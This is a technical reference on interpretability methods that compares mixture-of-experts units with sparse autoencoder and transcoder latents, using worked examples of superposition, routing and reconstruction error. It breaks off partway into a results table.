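# Experts versus sparse autoencoder latents as units for analysing language models

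## What experts and sparse autoencoder latents are

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which are set by training without any record of what each one is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from the weights and the activity inside a model, how it gets from a text to a prediction. To do this, they need units smaller than the whole model that a person can describe, count and switch off. This reference compares two kinds of unit, experts and the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Experts are sub-networks within many current models, and only a few of them run for any given token. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on the internal activity of a finished model. It breaks that activity into a long list of components,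 called latents.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token, and passes it through a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. Neither layer replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, as the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sets out:

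h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added, leaving aside some rescaling between layers. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask how much one part contributed.

### Why single neurons make poor units

The feed-forward layer has two steps. It multiplies its input x by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length:

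y = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The layer's neurons are the entries of the middle list after the function σ is applied. They look like natural units because σ acts on each one separately. In contrast, if one rotated all the axes of the residual stream and rotated the neighbouring weights to match, the model would behave identically, so there is no special reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to mean anything.

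Unfortunately most neurons in language models do not mean one thing either. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, described a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron of this kind is polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one concept is monosemantic. ("Concept" here covers any reusable piece of information, whether or not people have a word for it.)

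The leading explanation is superposition: the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. A small case shows how this can work. Take two dimensions and three concepts, and give each concept an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of the current vector with a concept's arrow measures how strongly that concept is present. When only A is active, the vector is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C. The two false readings, called interference, are harmless if the next step sets negative numbers to zero, as the common function ReLU does, because the readings then become the correct 1, 0 and 0.

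When A and B are active together, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU removes the −1, which leaves the correct two concepts at half strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and nothing is left. So the scheme is useful only if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The example also shows how polysemantic units arise. The first coordinate is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so it responds to all three concepts, even though each concept has its own direction.

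Networks do learn such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the resulting order of sizes as far fewer active concepts than neurons, far fewer neurons than concepts, and far fewer concepts than possible combinations of them.

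Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. In three dimensions, three concepts could have directions at exact right angles, with no interference, and still produce polysemantic neurons if those directions were not aligned with the neuron axes. The hypothesis is still a reason to look for units other than neurons.

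### Experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with N smaller ones, the experts E₁ to E_N, and adds a router. For each token the router computes one score per expert from the same input x that the experts receive. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and k is the number of active experts. It then turns their scores into routing weights, commonly with a softmax over the selected experts:

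gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), with j running over the selected experts

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with i running over the selected experts

Suppose there are four experts, with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. Experts 1 and 2 run, with routing weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output is 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x). Experts 3 and 4 do no computation for this token. Some designs also include shared experts, which run for every token and add their outputs to the sum.

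An expert in this equation is itself a feed-forward network with its own neurons, so it is much bigger than a neuron. Each selected expert contributes a whole vector, which changes with the input and is as wide as the residual stream. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of Wide Experts* that the router therefore controls which experts run without separating where they write, so two experts with quite different specialities can add to the same coordinates.

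Engineers introduced the mixture-of-experts design to add weights without adding much computation per token, not to make models readable. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls it the dominant choice for scaling language models. Many leading models therefore already have experts that researchers can study. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) lists 384 routed experts with 8 active in Kimi K2, and 128 with 4 active in gpt-oss-120b. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, one of Google's Gemma 4 models selects 8 of 128 experts and adds one shared expert, so it uses about 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token.

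Which tokens an expert handles may depend on the hardware as well as the language. Experts run on different processors, and if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the other processors sit idle. Developers therefore push the router towards an even spread, for instance by adding a term to the training loss. Li notes that an even load does not show that the experts have specialised usefully, and that a sensible division by meaning might well be uneven.

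### Sparse autoencoder latents and transcoders

An SAE starts from the superposition picture and tries to undo it. Researchers choose a site in a trained model, such as the residual stream after some block, and record the vector x that appears there for a very large number of tokens. They then train a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The list z is much longer than x, and its length is the dictionary size. Each entry of z, together with the matching column of D, is one latent: the entry gives an activation value for this token, and the column gives a direction that never changes. (Papers on SAEs often call latents "features".) The reconstruction x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its activation value, plus a constant. Training minimises

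‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the real vector and the reconstruction. The second adds up the activation values and penalises a large total, which pushes most of them to zero; λ sets how hard. Researchers usually hold each column of D at length 1. Otherwise training could shrink all the activation values and lengthen the directions to compensate, and the penalty would fall with no gain in sparsity. The penalty has a side effect, in that it also shrinks the values of latents that ought to be active. A common alternative, the top-k SAE, drops it and keeps only the k largest entries of z for each token. (This k counts latents and has nothing to do with the number of active experts.)

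Suppose an SAE has the right dictionary for the triangle of concepts, with three latents that use A, B and C as both encoder and decoder directions, and no constants. For the vector (1, 0), it computes latent values of 1, 0 and 0 and returns (1, 0) exactly. For A and B together, it computes 0.5 for both latents and returns a vector half as long as the original, so even the right dictionary can leave some reconstruction error. In practice, nobody knows the directions or how many there are beforehand, so researchers have to choose the dictionary size. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to the same layer of 512 neurons. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, used 2²⁰ latents, just over a million, for a single layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer and 8 active.

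An SAE fitted to a feed-forward layer's output can show which directions make up that output. It leaves open how the layer produced them. A transcoder addresses this by taking the layer's input x and trying to match the layer's output y:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), ŷ = Dz + c, with loss ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder uses almost the same formulas as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from the layer's input rather than to reconstruct its own input. A latent's encoder weights show what in the layer's input activates it, and its decoder direction shows what it then adds to the predicted output. The transcoder only approximates the layer, which computes its output y with its own neurons.

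| Unit | Input | What training aims to match | Contribution when active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | the layer's input | the next token of the text, together with the rest of the model | gᵢ Eᵢ(x), a vector whose direction varies with the input |
| SAE latent | the activation vector at one site | that same vector | a fixed direction times an activation value |
| Transcoder latent | a feed-forward layer's input | that layer's output | a fixed direction times an activation value |

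### The two positions

Elhage and colleagues described both approaches in 2022, when there was little evidence for either. One could build models without superposition, search an ordinary model for its overlapping directions after training, or combine the two. Their example of the first approach was the mixture of experts. An ordinary model computes every neuron on every token, even though neurons for German aren't needed on French text, so it is more efficient for each neuron to represent several rare concepts. They expected mixtures of experts to show less superposition because routing skips the computation for idle neurons, which removes much of that incentive.

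A toy experiment by Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) supports the prediction. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, they trained small networks to store 100 artificial concepts in 20 dimensions, either in one block or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The undivided network packed the most concepts into each dimension, and networks with more experts packed fewer. The undivided network also reconstructed its inputs somewhat better than the divided ones, though the gap narrowed with more experts. They call the looser packing "more monosemantic", but they measured overlap between directions, which can be low even when individual neurons still mix concepts.

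People who build interpretable architectures argue that the parts of the running model should themselves be interpretable, so that a researcher can read or change a labelled part directly. An SAE latent belongs to a separate network, so acting on it means translating through the encoder and decoder, and the SAE's dictionary is not guaranteed to be complete or unique. Mankash and colleagues make this case for a layer they designed so that its output coordinates can be read one by one. Herbst and colleagues extend it to ordinary mixtures of experts, arguing that the experts already exist, whereas covering every layer with SAEs takes a lot of computation.

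Before they settled on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, even letting only one neuron fire at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model is certain in that case and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so sharing the neuron gives better predictions. They concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic.

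That is a good argument against perfection but a weaker one against experts as units. The example depends on having too few neurons. With three neurons, each dedicated to a different one of the concepts, the loss could fall to practically zero without any neuron representing more than one concept. The failed models also enforced sparsity neuron by neuron and had no routed experts, and an expert might have a describable function even if some of its neurons do not.

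The stronger part of the case for SAEs is their generality. Researchers can fit a dictionary to any trained model whose activations they can record, including one with no experts. Such models are still appearing. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family with both dense and mixture-of-experts members. Researchers can also fit a dictionary to attention outputs or to the residual stream, where a standard mixture-of-experts model has no experts. And they can choose to have a thousand latents or a million, while the number of experts is fixed before the model is trained.

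Mankash and colleagues call the approaches complementary. They fitted SAEs to the output of their own readable layer, reasoning that a dictionary can still split or refine what the native coordinates hold.

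## Choosing the unit and deciding when it is active

In this literature, "expert" refers to at least five different units, ranging from a single neuron to a network with hundreds of neurons. A finding about one may not hold for another, so comparing experts with SAE latents first requires identifying which kind of expert a paper studied.

### Five units that researchers call experts

The whole expert of a standard model is the network Eᵢ in the layer equation. In current models it usually has a gated form, SwiGLU, which multiplies two readings of the input:

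h = Swish(Gx) ⊙ Ux

Eᵢ(x) = Vh

Here G, U and V are the expert's weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The entries of h are the expert's neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, each expert has 704 neurons and the residual stream has 2,816 entries (Bistras and Johnson, 2026, *The Router Already Knows*). An expert's output is a weighted sum of the 704 columns of V, so it lies in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the residual stream's width. The output's direction within that subspace can change from token to token.

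A second unit is the neuron inside an expert, scaled by the expert's routing weight. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, show that a mixture-of-experts layer is the same thing as one wide, sparse feed-forward layer. Multiply each expert's neuron values by its routing weight, join the lists end to end, and join the V matrices side by side:

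z = [g₁h₁, g₂h₂, …, g_N h_N]

y = [V₁ V₂ … V_N] z

In the earlier example of four experts, experts 1 and 2 run with weights 0.73 and 0.27. If each expert has two neurons, with values (2, 0) in expert 1 and (1, 4) in expert 2, the long list is (1.46, 0, 0.27, 1.08, 0, 0, 0, 0). Writing the layer this way introduces no reconstruction error. One layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 90,112 routed neurons, of which 5,632 run for each token.

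Most neurons that run have non-zero outputs, however. In a layer with 8 experts of 2,048 neurons each and 2 experts active, Yang and colleagues counted about 4,091 non-zero neurons out of 4,096 when the experts used GELU, another smooth activation function. With ReLU, the count fell to about 166. Their own design, MoE-X, therefore uses ReLU experts. Its router uses simple statistics of each expert's weights and the current input to estimate how likely that expert's neurons are to be positive, then selects the experts with the lowest estimates so that few neurons are active.

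PEER shrinks the expert itself to one neuron. He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, gives each expert a vector u that reads the input and a vector v that it writes:

E(x) = σ(u·x) v

One layer holds 1,048,576 (1,024²) of these experts. Scoring them all for every token would be slow, so the router computes a query vector from x, splits it in two, and compares each half with its own list of 1,024 short keys. Each expert corresponds to a pair of keys, one from each list, and its score is the sum of the two keys' scores. The 16 best experts must therefore come from the 16 best keys in each list, which leaves 256 pairs to check. The layer runs eight of these searches in parallel and in effect builds a small feed-forward network for each token, using up to 128 neurons from a shared pool.

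*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) goes further and removes σ. Each expert then adds g(u·x)v, and only the router can switch it off. If k neurons run and their routing weights are held fixed, the layer is a linear map of rank at most k, meaning that its output can vary in at most k independent directions.

PEER has to store every expert separately. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, calculate that a million one-neuron experts need 4.3 billion parameters per layer at a width of 2,048. Their model stores halves instead. In the horizontal version of Monet, a first half computes neuron values and a second half turns them into an output. The expert that combines first half i with second half j is

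Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

With 512 halves of each kind, each layer has 512 × 512 = 262,144 composed experts. A vertical version splits the expert so that each half contains half of the neurons and writes half of the output coordinates. In both versions, the router weights the two halves separately, and the composed expert's routing weight is the product of those weights.

These experts are less separate than the count suggests. Leaving out the constants, and writing g and g′ for the two sets of weights, one router head's output in the horizontal version is

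Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ g′ⱼ Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx) = Σⱼ g′ⱼ Vⱼ (Σᵢ gᵢ σ(Uᵢx))

The layer computes the right-hand side. It blends the selected first halves and passes the blend through the selected second halves, so it never computes any composed expert's output separately. If the router selects three first halves and three second halves, nine composed experts are active, but the router has made only six choices. Switching off one first half would switch off all 512 composed experts that share it. Yang and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains Monet's weak results in their chess tests.

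Mankash and colleagues designed the Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) layer to have readable outputs. It divides the output among experts, rather than dividing the weights. In their final models, the residual stream has 768 entries and each layer has 768 experts. Each expert takes the entire input, passes it through 8 neurons, and returns a single number, which goes into an output coordinate that no other expert can write to. The router selects 38 experts, so the other 730 coordinates receive nothing. This separation holds only for a single layer's output, because Mankash and colleagues note that attention and later layers can mix the coordinates again. Since each expert has its own coordinate, a label for the coordinate is also a label for the expert.

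The unit can change even within one paper. Herbst and colleagues tested the neurons inside experts for polysemanticity, then labelled whole experts. The neuron results make the expert labels more plausible, but an expert made up of several hundred monosemantic neurons could still perform many unrelated functions.

### Fixed directions and small networks

These units differ from each other, and from latents, in the form of what they add. A latent adds a number times a fixed direction. An expert with m neurons adds

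g E(x) = g h₁(x) v₁ + g h₂(x) v₂ + … + g hₘ(x) vₘ

where v₁ to vₘ are the columns of V. Suppose that m is 2, with v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). If one token gives neuron values of 3 and 1, the expert writes along (3, 1). If another gives 1 and 3, it writes along (1, 3), which is 53 degrees away. No single direction describes this expert, so a label for it has to describe an operation, or at least a family of outputs.

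When m is 1, the sum has one term and the difference disappears. With a ReLU neuron, the two units are

one-neuron expert: [g(x) ReLU(u·x + b)] v

transcoder latent: [ReLU(w·x + b)] d

In both lines, the bracketed term is a single number and the vector after it is fixed. If g(x) is always 1, the expert is a transcoder latent. Neurons in the wide rewriting have the same form except for their activation function, so a researcher can treat any standard mixture-of-experts layer as something like a very wide transcoder that is part of the model itself.

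The extra gate matters when someone reads the weights. A transcoder latent's encoder direction w determines both whether it is active and how strongly. In PEER, the keys determine whether the router selects an expert, and u determines how strongly the neuron then responds. Suppose u·x + b is 2 on two tokens. If the expert gets a routing weight of 0.3 on one token and isn't selected on the other, its activation values are 0.6 and 0, and this difference can't be predicted from u alone. The gate also depends on the other experts' scores. In a top-k transcoder, other latents can affect whether a latent is active, because only the k largest are kept, but they don't rescale its value.

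Gated neurons need another adjustment. Their values can be negative, so a neuron pushes along v on some tokens and along −v on others. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each one as two units, one per sign. They also recover an approximate encoder direction for each. Call the neuron's two readings of the input p (from G) and q (from U). When p is large, Swish barely changes it, and the neuron's value is roughly

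pq = ¼[(p + q)² − (p − q)²]

The value is large and positive only when p and q are large together, and large and negative only when they are far apart. The two encoder directions are therefore the sum and difference of the neuron's two weight rows.

Transcoder training often recovers a model's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 published transcoders for latents whose encoder and decoder both closely matched those of one neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means the same direction). In the late layers of Gemma models, matching latents made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the 1B model and 37.1% for the 27B model. They were active far more often than other latents, accounting for 57.9% of all activations in the 1B model and 82.8% in the 27B model. Matches were usually much less common in early layers. So in late layers, choosing latents over neurons may change less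 than one would expect, at least for the units active most often. The matched neurons were in ordinary feed-forward layers, and I would not assume the same rate for neurons inside experts.

A fixed direction makes it easier to trace effects between layers. If an earlier latent adds its direction d scaled by its activation z, and a later latent reads along w, the direct effect of the first on the second is z(w·d). The activation z changes with the input, but w·d is a constant that can be computed once from the weights. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this property to split circuits, the chains of units behind a behaviour, into a part that depends on the input and a part that does not. An expert with 704 neurons has 704 of these constants for every later latent, and their relative weights change with the token.

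### Small networks fitted after training

Fixed directions can also split up an operation that the model performs as a whole. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe transcoders that represented addition as a lookup table, with separate latents for facts such as 6 + 9 ending in 5. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. If so, a single unit that applies a transformation could replace many of these latents.

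A unit of this kind doesn't have to come from the model's own training. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, take a finished dense layer and fit a Mixture of Decoders to imitate it. An encoder first computes a list z of neuron values, as long as the original layer's list and just as dense. A router then selects K experts, and each applies its own matrix to the same z:

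ŷ = Σ aₙ Wₙ z, with n running over the selected experts

For the smallest GPT-2 model, z has 3,072 entries, the output has 768, and there are 21,490 experts. Separate matrices would take about 51 billion parameters. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by building every matrix from one shared matrix D and one short vector cₙ:

Wₙ = diag(cₙ) D

The matrix diag(cₙ) multiplies each output coordinate by its own factor. Each expert then needs only 768 numbers of its own, and all the Wₙ together take about 19 million parameters. The drawback is that the experts can only rescale the coordinates of the same shared output, Dz. For example, if Dz is (2, 1, −1), an expert with c = (1, 0.1, 2) turns it into (2, 0.1, −2), and an expert with c = (0.1, 3, 0.1) turns it into (0.2, 3, −0.1).

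They argue that these experts are preferable to transcoder latents because an expert's weight matrix can have a higher rank. If no entry of cₙ is zero, the rescaling is invertible, so Wₙ has the same rank as D, which can be as high as 768. When the selection of active units is fixed and the input varies, a transcoder with K active latents can only combine K decoder directions, so with K = 32 its outputs stay within 32 of the 768 dimensions. A single Mixture of Decoders expert can cover all 768. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about small changes to the input, showing that the matrix describing a transcoder's response to them has a rank no higher than the number of active latents.

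The argument applies to groups of inputs that share the same active units. On a single token, even one decoder direction could match the layer's output exactly, and a transcoder can use different latents for different tokens. But it may need very many latents to approximate the layer closely over many inputs this way, which would make it resemble a lookup table. Full rank also does not show whether an expert has a describable function.

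Lindsey and colleagues' own method, MOLT, gives each unit a separate matrix and saves parameters by keeping its rank low. A unit adds

φ(e·x − b) UVx

where φ is an activation function, the direction e determines when the unit acts, and the product UV transforms the input. In their version for Claude 3.5 Haiku the ranks run from 32 to 512. They suspect that low-rank units have narrower and more readable roles than the full-rank experts of a Mixture of Decoders, though they had not yet compared the two closely. Since a MOLT unit has no fixed output direction, they study it together with SAE latents, as the step that turns one latent into another.

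Bistras and Johnson combine the two origins differently. They fit latents to the expert outputs of Gemma 4 26B-A4B after training, but let the model's router do part of the selection. Each of the 128 experts has a bank of 512 latents. When the router selects eight experts, only latents in those experts' banks can be active, with at most four per bank. Each latent still has a fixed direction, so it is an SAE latent with a native gate.

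We can sort all of these units by whether training the model produced them and whether each one writes along a single direction.

| | Single fixed direction | Small network, direction varies with the input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with the model | neuron inside a standard or MoE-X expert; PEER expert; Schug's linear expert; MoWE coordinate | whole expert of a standard model; Monet's composed expert |
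| Fitted afterwards | SAE latent; transcoder latent; Bistras and Johnson's router-gated latent | Mixture of Decoders expert; MOLT transform |

MoWE fits its cell only on the output side, because an expert with eight neurons computes the number that goes into each coordinate.

Whole experts and SAE latents, the units usually compared, differ in both origin and form in this table. If one is easier to label, we can't tell from this comparison alone whether the reason is its origin or its form. Comparing PEER experts with transcoder latents would come closer to isolating the effect of origin, and comparing whole experts with the neurons inside them would isolate the effect of form within a single model.

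### Deciding when a unit is active

To describe a unit, researchers collect texts on which it is active, so they need a measure of activity. For a latent, that measure is its activation value, which is zero when the latent is inactive. If the latent's direction has length 1, the value is also the length of the vector it adds.

For an expert, the routing weight looks like the natural equivalent, and Park and colleagues rank the tokens for each Monet expert by it. Herbst and colleagues object that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to act. The expert may then return a vector close to zero. Adding up its neuron values doesn't solve the problem, because the total does not reflect the expert's final output. They measure the length of what the expert adds to the residual stream:

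activity = gᵢ ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

Suppose the router gives one expert a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.1, with other selected experts sharing the remaining 0.3. If the first expert's output has length 0.5 and the second's has length 8, their contributions have lengths of 0.3 and 0.8. Ranking by routing weight would put the first expert ahead even though the second contributes more. In MoE-X the routing weight is even less suitable, since it reflects an estimate of how few of the expert's neurons will be active rather than how much the expert will contribute.

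Weight times output length also works for the other units in the table. A one-neuron expert adds g h v, so if v has length 1, the measure is g|h|, the size of the expert's activation value. For a MoWE coordinate, the measure is the coordinate's absolute value. It is harder to apply to Monet because the layer never computes the composed expert's output, so an analyst would have to compute it first.

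Units with smooth activation functions are almost never exactly zero, so a nonzero value does not show that they are active. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a neuron as active only if it is among roughly the 50 largest in its layer, after the split by sign. They apply this cut-off to each layer separately because typical sizes vary between layers in many models. When Mankash and colleagues search requests for informative coordinates, they adjust for scale by dividing each value by the average size of all 768 values at the same token and layer. They then keep each coordinate's largest result in the request.

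Herbst and colleagues also use the maximum to score whole texts, so a text's score for an expert is the expert's highest activity on any token in it. A text with one strong response therefore scores higher than a text with many weak ones. This helps find clear examples, but they show the expert at its most active and may not reflect its usual behaviour.

Ranking experts over an entire corpus also requires choosing a measure. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from pruning, which removes experts to save memory. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) compares the main measures.

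*Higher-order pruning* scores an expert by how often the router selects it, the sum of its output norms ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the average of those norms over the tokens on which it runs, or the average of gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ over the same tokens.

Frequency, total contribution and average contribution can rank experts very differently. Suppose expert A runs on 1,000 tokens and contributes a vector of length 0.1 each time, while expert B runs on 10 tokens and contributes a vector of length 5 each time. A ranks first by frequency and by total contribution, 100 against 50, but B's average contribution per token it runs on is 50 times as large. A researcher looking for specialists would want the average, while one looking for the experts that contribute most to a layer's output would want the total.

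Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, derive the weighted average from the error that pruning causes. When they remove expert j, the router promotes some expert i that it would not otherwise have selected. The main part of the error is the difference between the two contributions, and its length is at most

gⱼ (‖Eⱼ(x)‖ + ‖Eᵢ(x)‖)

Expert j contributes gⱼ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ to this bound, the same quantity that Herbst and colleagues use. Lasby and colleagues average it only over tokens that reach the expert, so that being rarely used does not lower an expert's score. In their tests on generative tasks, pruning by this score preserved performance better than pruning by frequency. *KEEP* (2026) likewise calls frequency and routing weight, taken alone, bad indicators of an expert's contribution.

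Other results are mixed. Lasby and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 16 criteria in which the unweighted output length did best. *UMoE* (2026), which prunes experts for a particular domain and then rebuilds the full set from the survivors, found frequency competitive with the weighted average and the unweighted length weaker. Frequency may do well there because the calibration texts all come from the target domain, so a count shows which experts the domain uses. Pruning tests which experts a model can do without, which is a different problem from choosing texts to label. Frequency cannot help with that choice because it gives each expert one number and cannot rank the tokens on which that expert runs.

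Length has its own blind spot, which is direction. Two experts can each add a long vector and cancel each other out. Zhuo and colleagues offer a measure that takes direction into account, using an SAE fitted to the layer's output y. For an active latent with encoder direction w and constant b, the activation value splits exactly into one term per selected expert:

w·y + b = Σ gⱼ (w·Eⱼ(x)) + b

Each term shows how far one expert pushed that latent up or down. In the earlier example, two experts made contributions with lengths of 0.3 and 0.8. If w has length 1, the shorter vector points along w and the longer one is at right angles to it, then the terms are 0.3 and 0, and only the expert with the smaller contribution activates the latent. Zhuo and colleagues count only positive terms. An expert that pushes a latent down hard enough leaves it inactive, so the strongest negative terms would never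 enter the data, and statistics on the remaining negative terms would be biased.

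## Checking whether the units add up to the model's computation

Before labelling any units, a researcher should check that they account for what the model does. Papers call such units faithful, but they use the word for three different claims. The first is that the units' contributions add up exactly to the layer's real output on every input. The second is that the units are native, meaning that the model itself computes each contribution on the way to its prediction. The third is that a person's description of a unit accurately predicts when it acts and what it changes.

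In a standard mixture-of-experts model, the experts' weighted outputs add up exactly to the layer's output, and the experts are native units, because the layer computes its output as y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x). The neurons inside the experts have both properties too, since Yang and colleagues' rewriting of the layer as one wide, sparse layer introduces no error. The weighted outputs of Monet's composed experts also add up exactly, but the layer never computes them one at a time. In every case the sum covers only the feed-forward layer and leaves out what attention adds to the residual stream.

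Neither property makes a description accurate. If someone labels an expert "German text", the expert contributes the same vector whether the label is right or wrong. An expert with 704 neurons has no reconstruction error because nobody has simplified it, but the error appears once someone replaces it with something short enough to describe.

The two-neuron expert from the previous section writes (3, 1) on one token and (1, 3) on another. A researcher who summarises it by its average output, (2, 2), is off by (1, −1) on the first token. That error has length 1.41, while the real output has length 3.16. An SAE makes this kind of simplification from the start, so its error is visible immediately. Comparing an SAE's reconstruction error with an expert's error of zero therefore compares a summary with an expert that has not yet been summarised.

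### Why an exact sum cannot choose the unit

Very many sets of units add up exactly, including useless ones. Suppose that a layer's output is (3, 1). In the model's own coordinates, this is

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The same vector is

2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) − 1.41 × (−0.71, 0.71)

The total is still (3, 1). This works in any number of dimensions. For any full set of perpendicular directions r₁ to r_d of length 1,

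y = Σ (rᵢ·y) rᵢ

The sum would remain exact on every input even if the directions were random. Mankash and colleagues use such a random rotation as a control when they score labels, because it keeps all the information in the output and changes only the axes.

Experts can be scrambled in a similar way. If we shuffle the 90,112 neurons of one Gemma 4 26B-A4B layer into 128 random groups, each as large as an expert, the groups' contributions still add up to the layer's output, but the shuffle destroys the sparsity. The 5,632 neurons that run for a token belong to 8 experts. After the shuffle they would be spread over all the groups, at about 44 per group, so practically every group would be active on every token. The reason to prefer real experts to random groups is therefore that the router switches an expert's neurons on and off together.

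Requiring units to be native rules out the rotated axes and the random groups but leaves many bad candidates. For example, the polysemantic neuron from the first section, which responds to both academic citations and Korean text, is native and is one term in an exact sum.

SAE latents are not native, but they can have an exact sum as well. Call the reconstruction error ε, so that ε = x − x̂. Then

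x = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ + ε

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. This holds by definition. It would hold for a dictionary of random directions too, with a larger ε. Since anyone can get an exact sum by keeping the remainder, exactness can't show whether experts or latents are the better unit. The useful questions are how large the remainder is and whether the model needs what is in it.

### What an SAE's error can hide

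In the three-concept triangle from the first section, even an SAE with the right dictionary returned only half of the vector for A and B together. It found both concepts but left the other half of the vector in the error, ε = (0.25, 0.43).

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) add the autoencoder's reconstruction error back at each site and treat it as a node in the circuit, alongside the latents. The model then behaves exactly as it did before, and researchers can still change one latent at a time. Raising latent i by δ adds δdᵢ to the activation x and leaves the other latents and the error unchanged.

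The error node also shows how much of an effect the latents fail to explain. If a later unit reads the vector along w, its reading splits into

w·x = w·c + Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·ε

Suppose that the constant adds nothing and the later unit's reading is 5, with 2 coming from the latents and 3 from the error. A circuit diagram that showed only the latents might look complete but would omit most of what produced the reading. Adding an error node makes the total correct but doesn't show which concepts the missing 3 represents. In an expert-based analysis of the same feed-forward layer, the researcher could trace the 3 to particular experts, but might still not know what it represents.

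The error also varies with the input, which complicates interventions. Switching off a unit in an early layer changes the activations in later layers, and so changes the errors of the SAEs there. An analysis that holds those errors at their old values misses part of the model's response.

In *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations either with their SAE reconstructions or with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions more. So an SAE's errors tend to lie in directions that affect later layers more than random errors would, and a small squared error can understate the effect on predictions.

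Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the SAE's error vector, and predicted the error's length much better. Larger SAEs mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. The half of the error that the linear function did not predict seemed to contain fewer unlearned concepts than the other half, but it still accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions. If that is right, a larger dictionary will recover some of the missing computation, but part of the error may not consist of sparse, fixed directions.

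### Running a model on its reconstructions

A substitution test drops ε and makes the model continue from x̂. If the predictions get much worse, the latents have missed something the model uses. Papers usually report the result as a loss in nats (the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token) or as perplexity, which is e raised to that loss; lower is better for both.

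Yang and colleagues ran this test on a GPT-2 small that they had trained themselves, alongside a larger GPT-2, their own MoE-X, and Switch, a standard mixture of experts. These are the perplexities on four collections of text:

| Text | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small with an SAE | Switch, small | MoE-X, small | GPT-2 medium | Switch, medium | MoE-X, medium |
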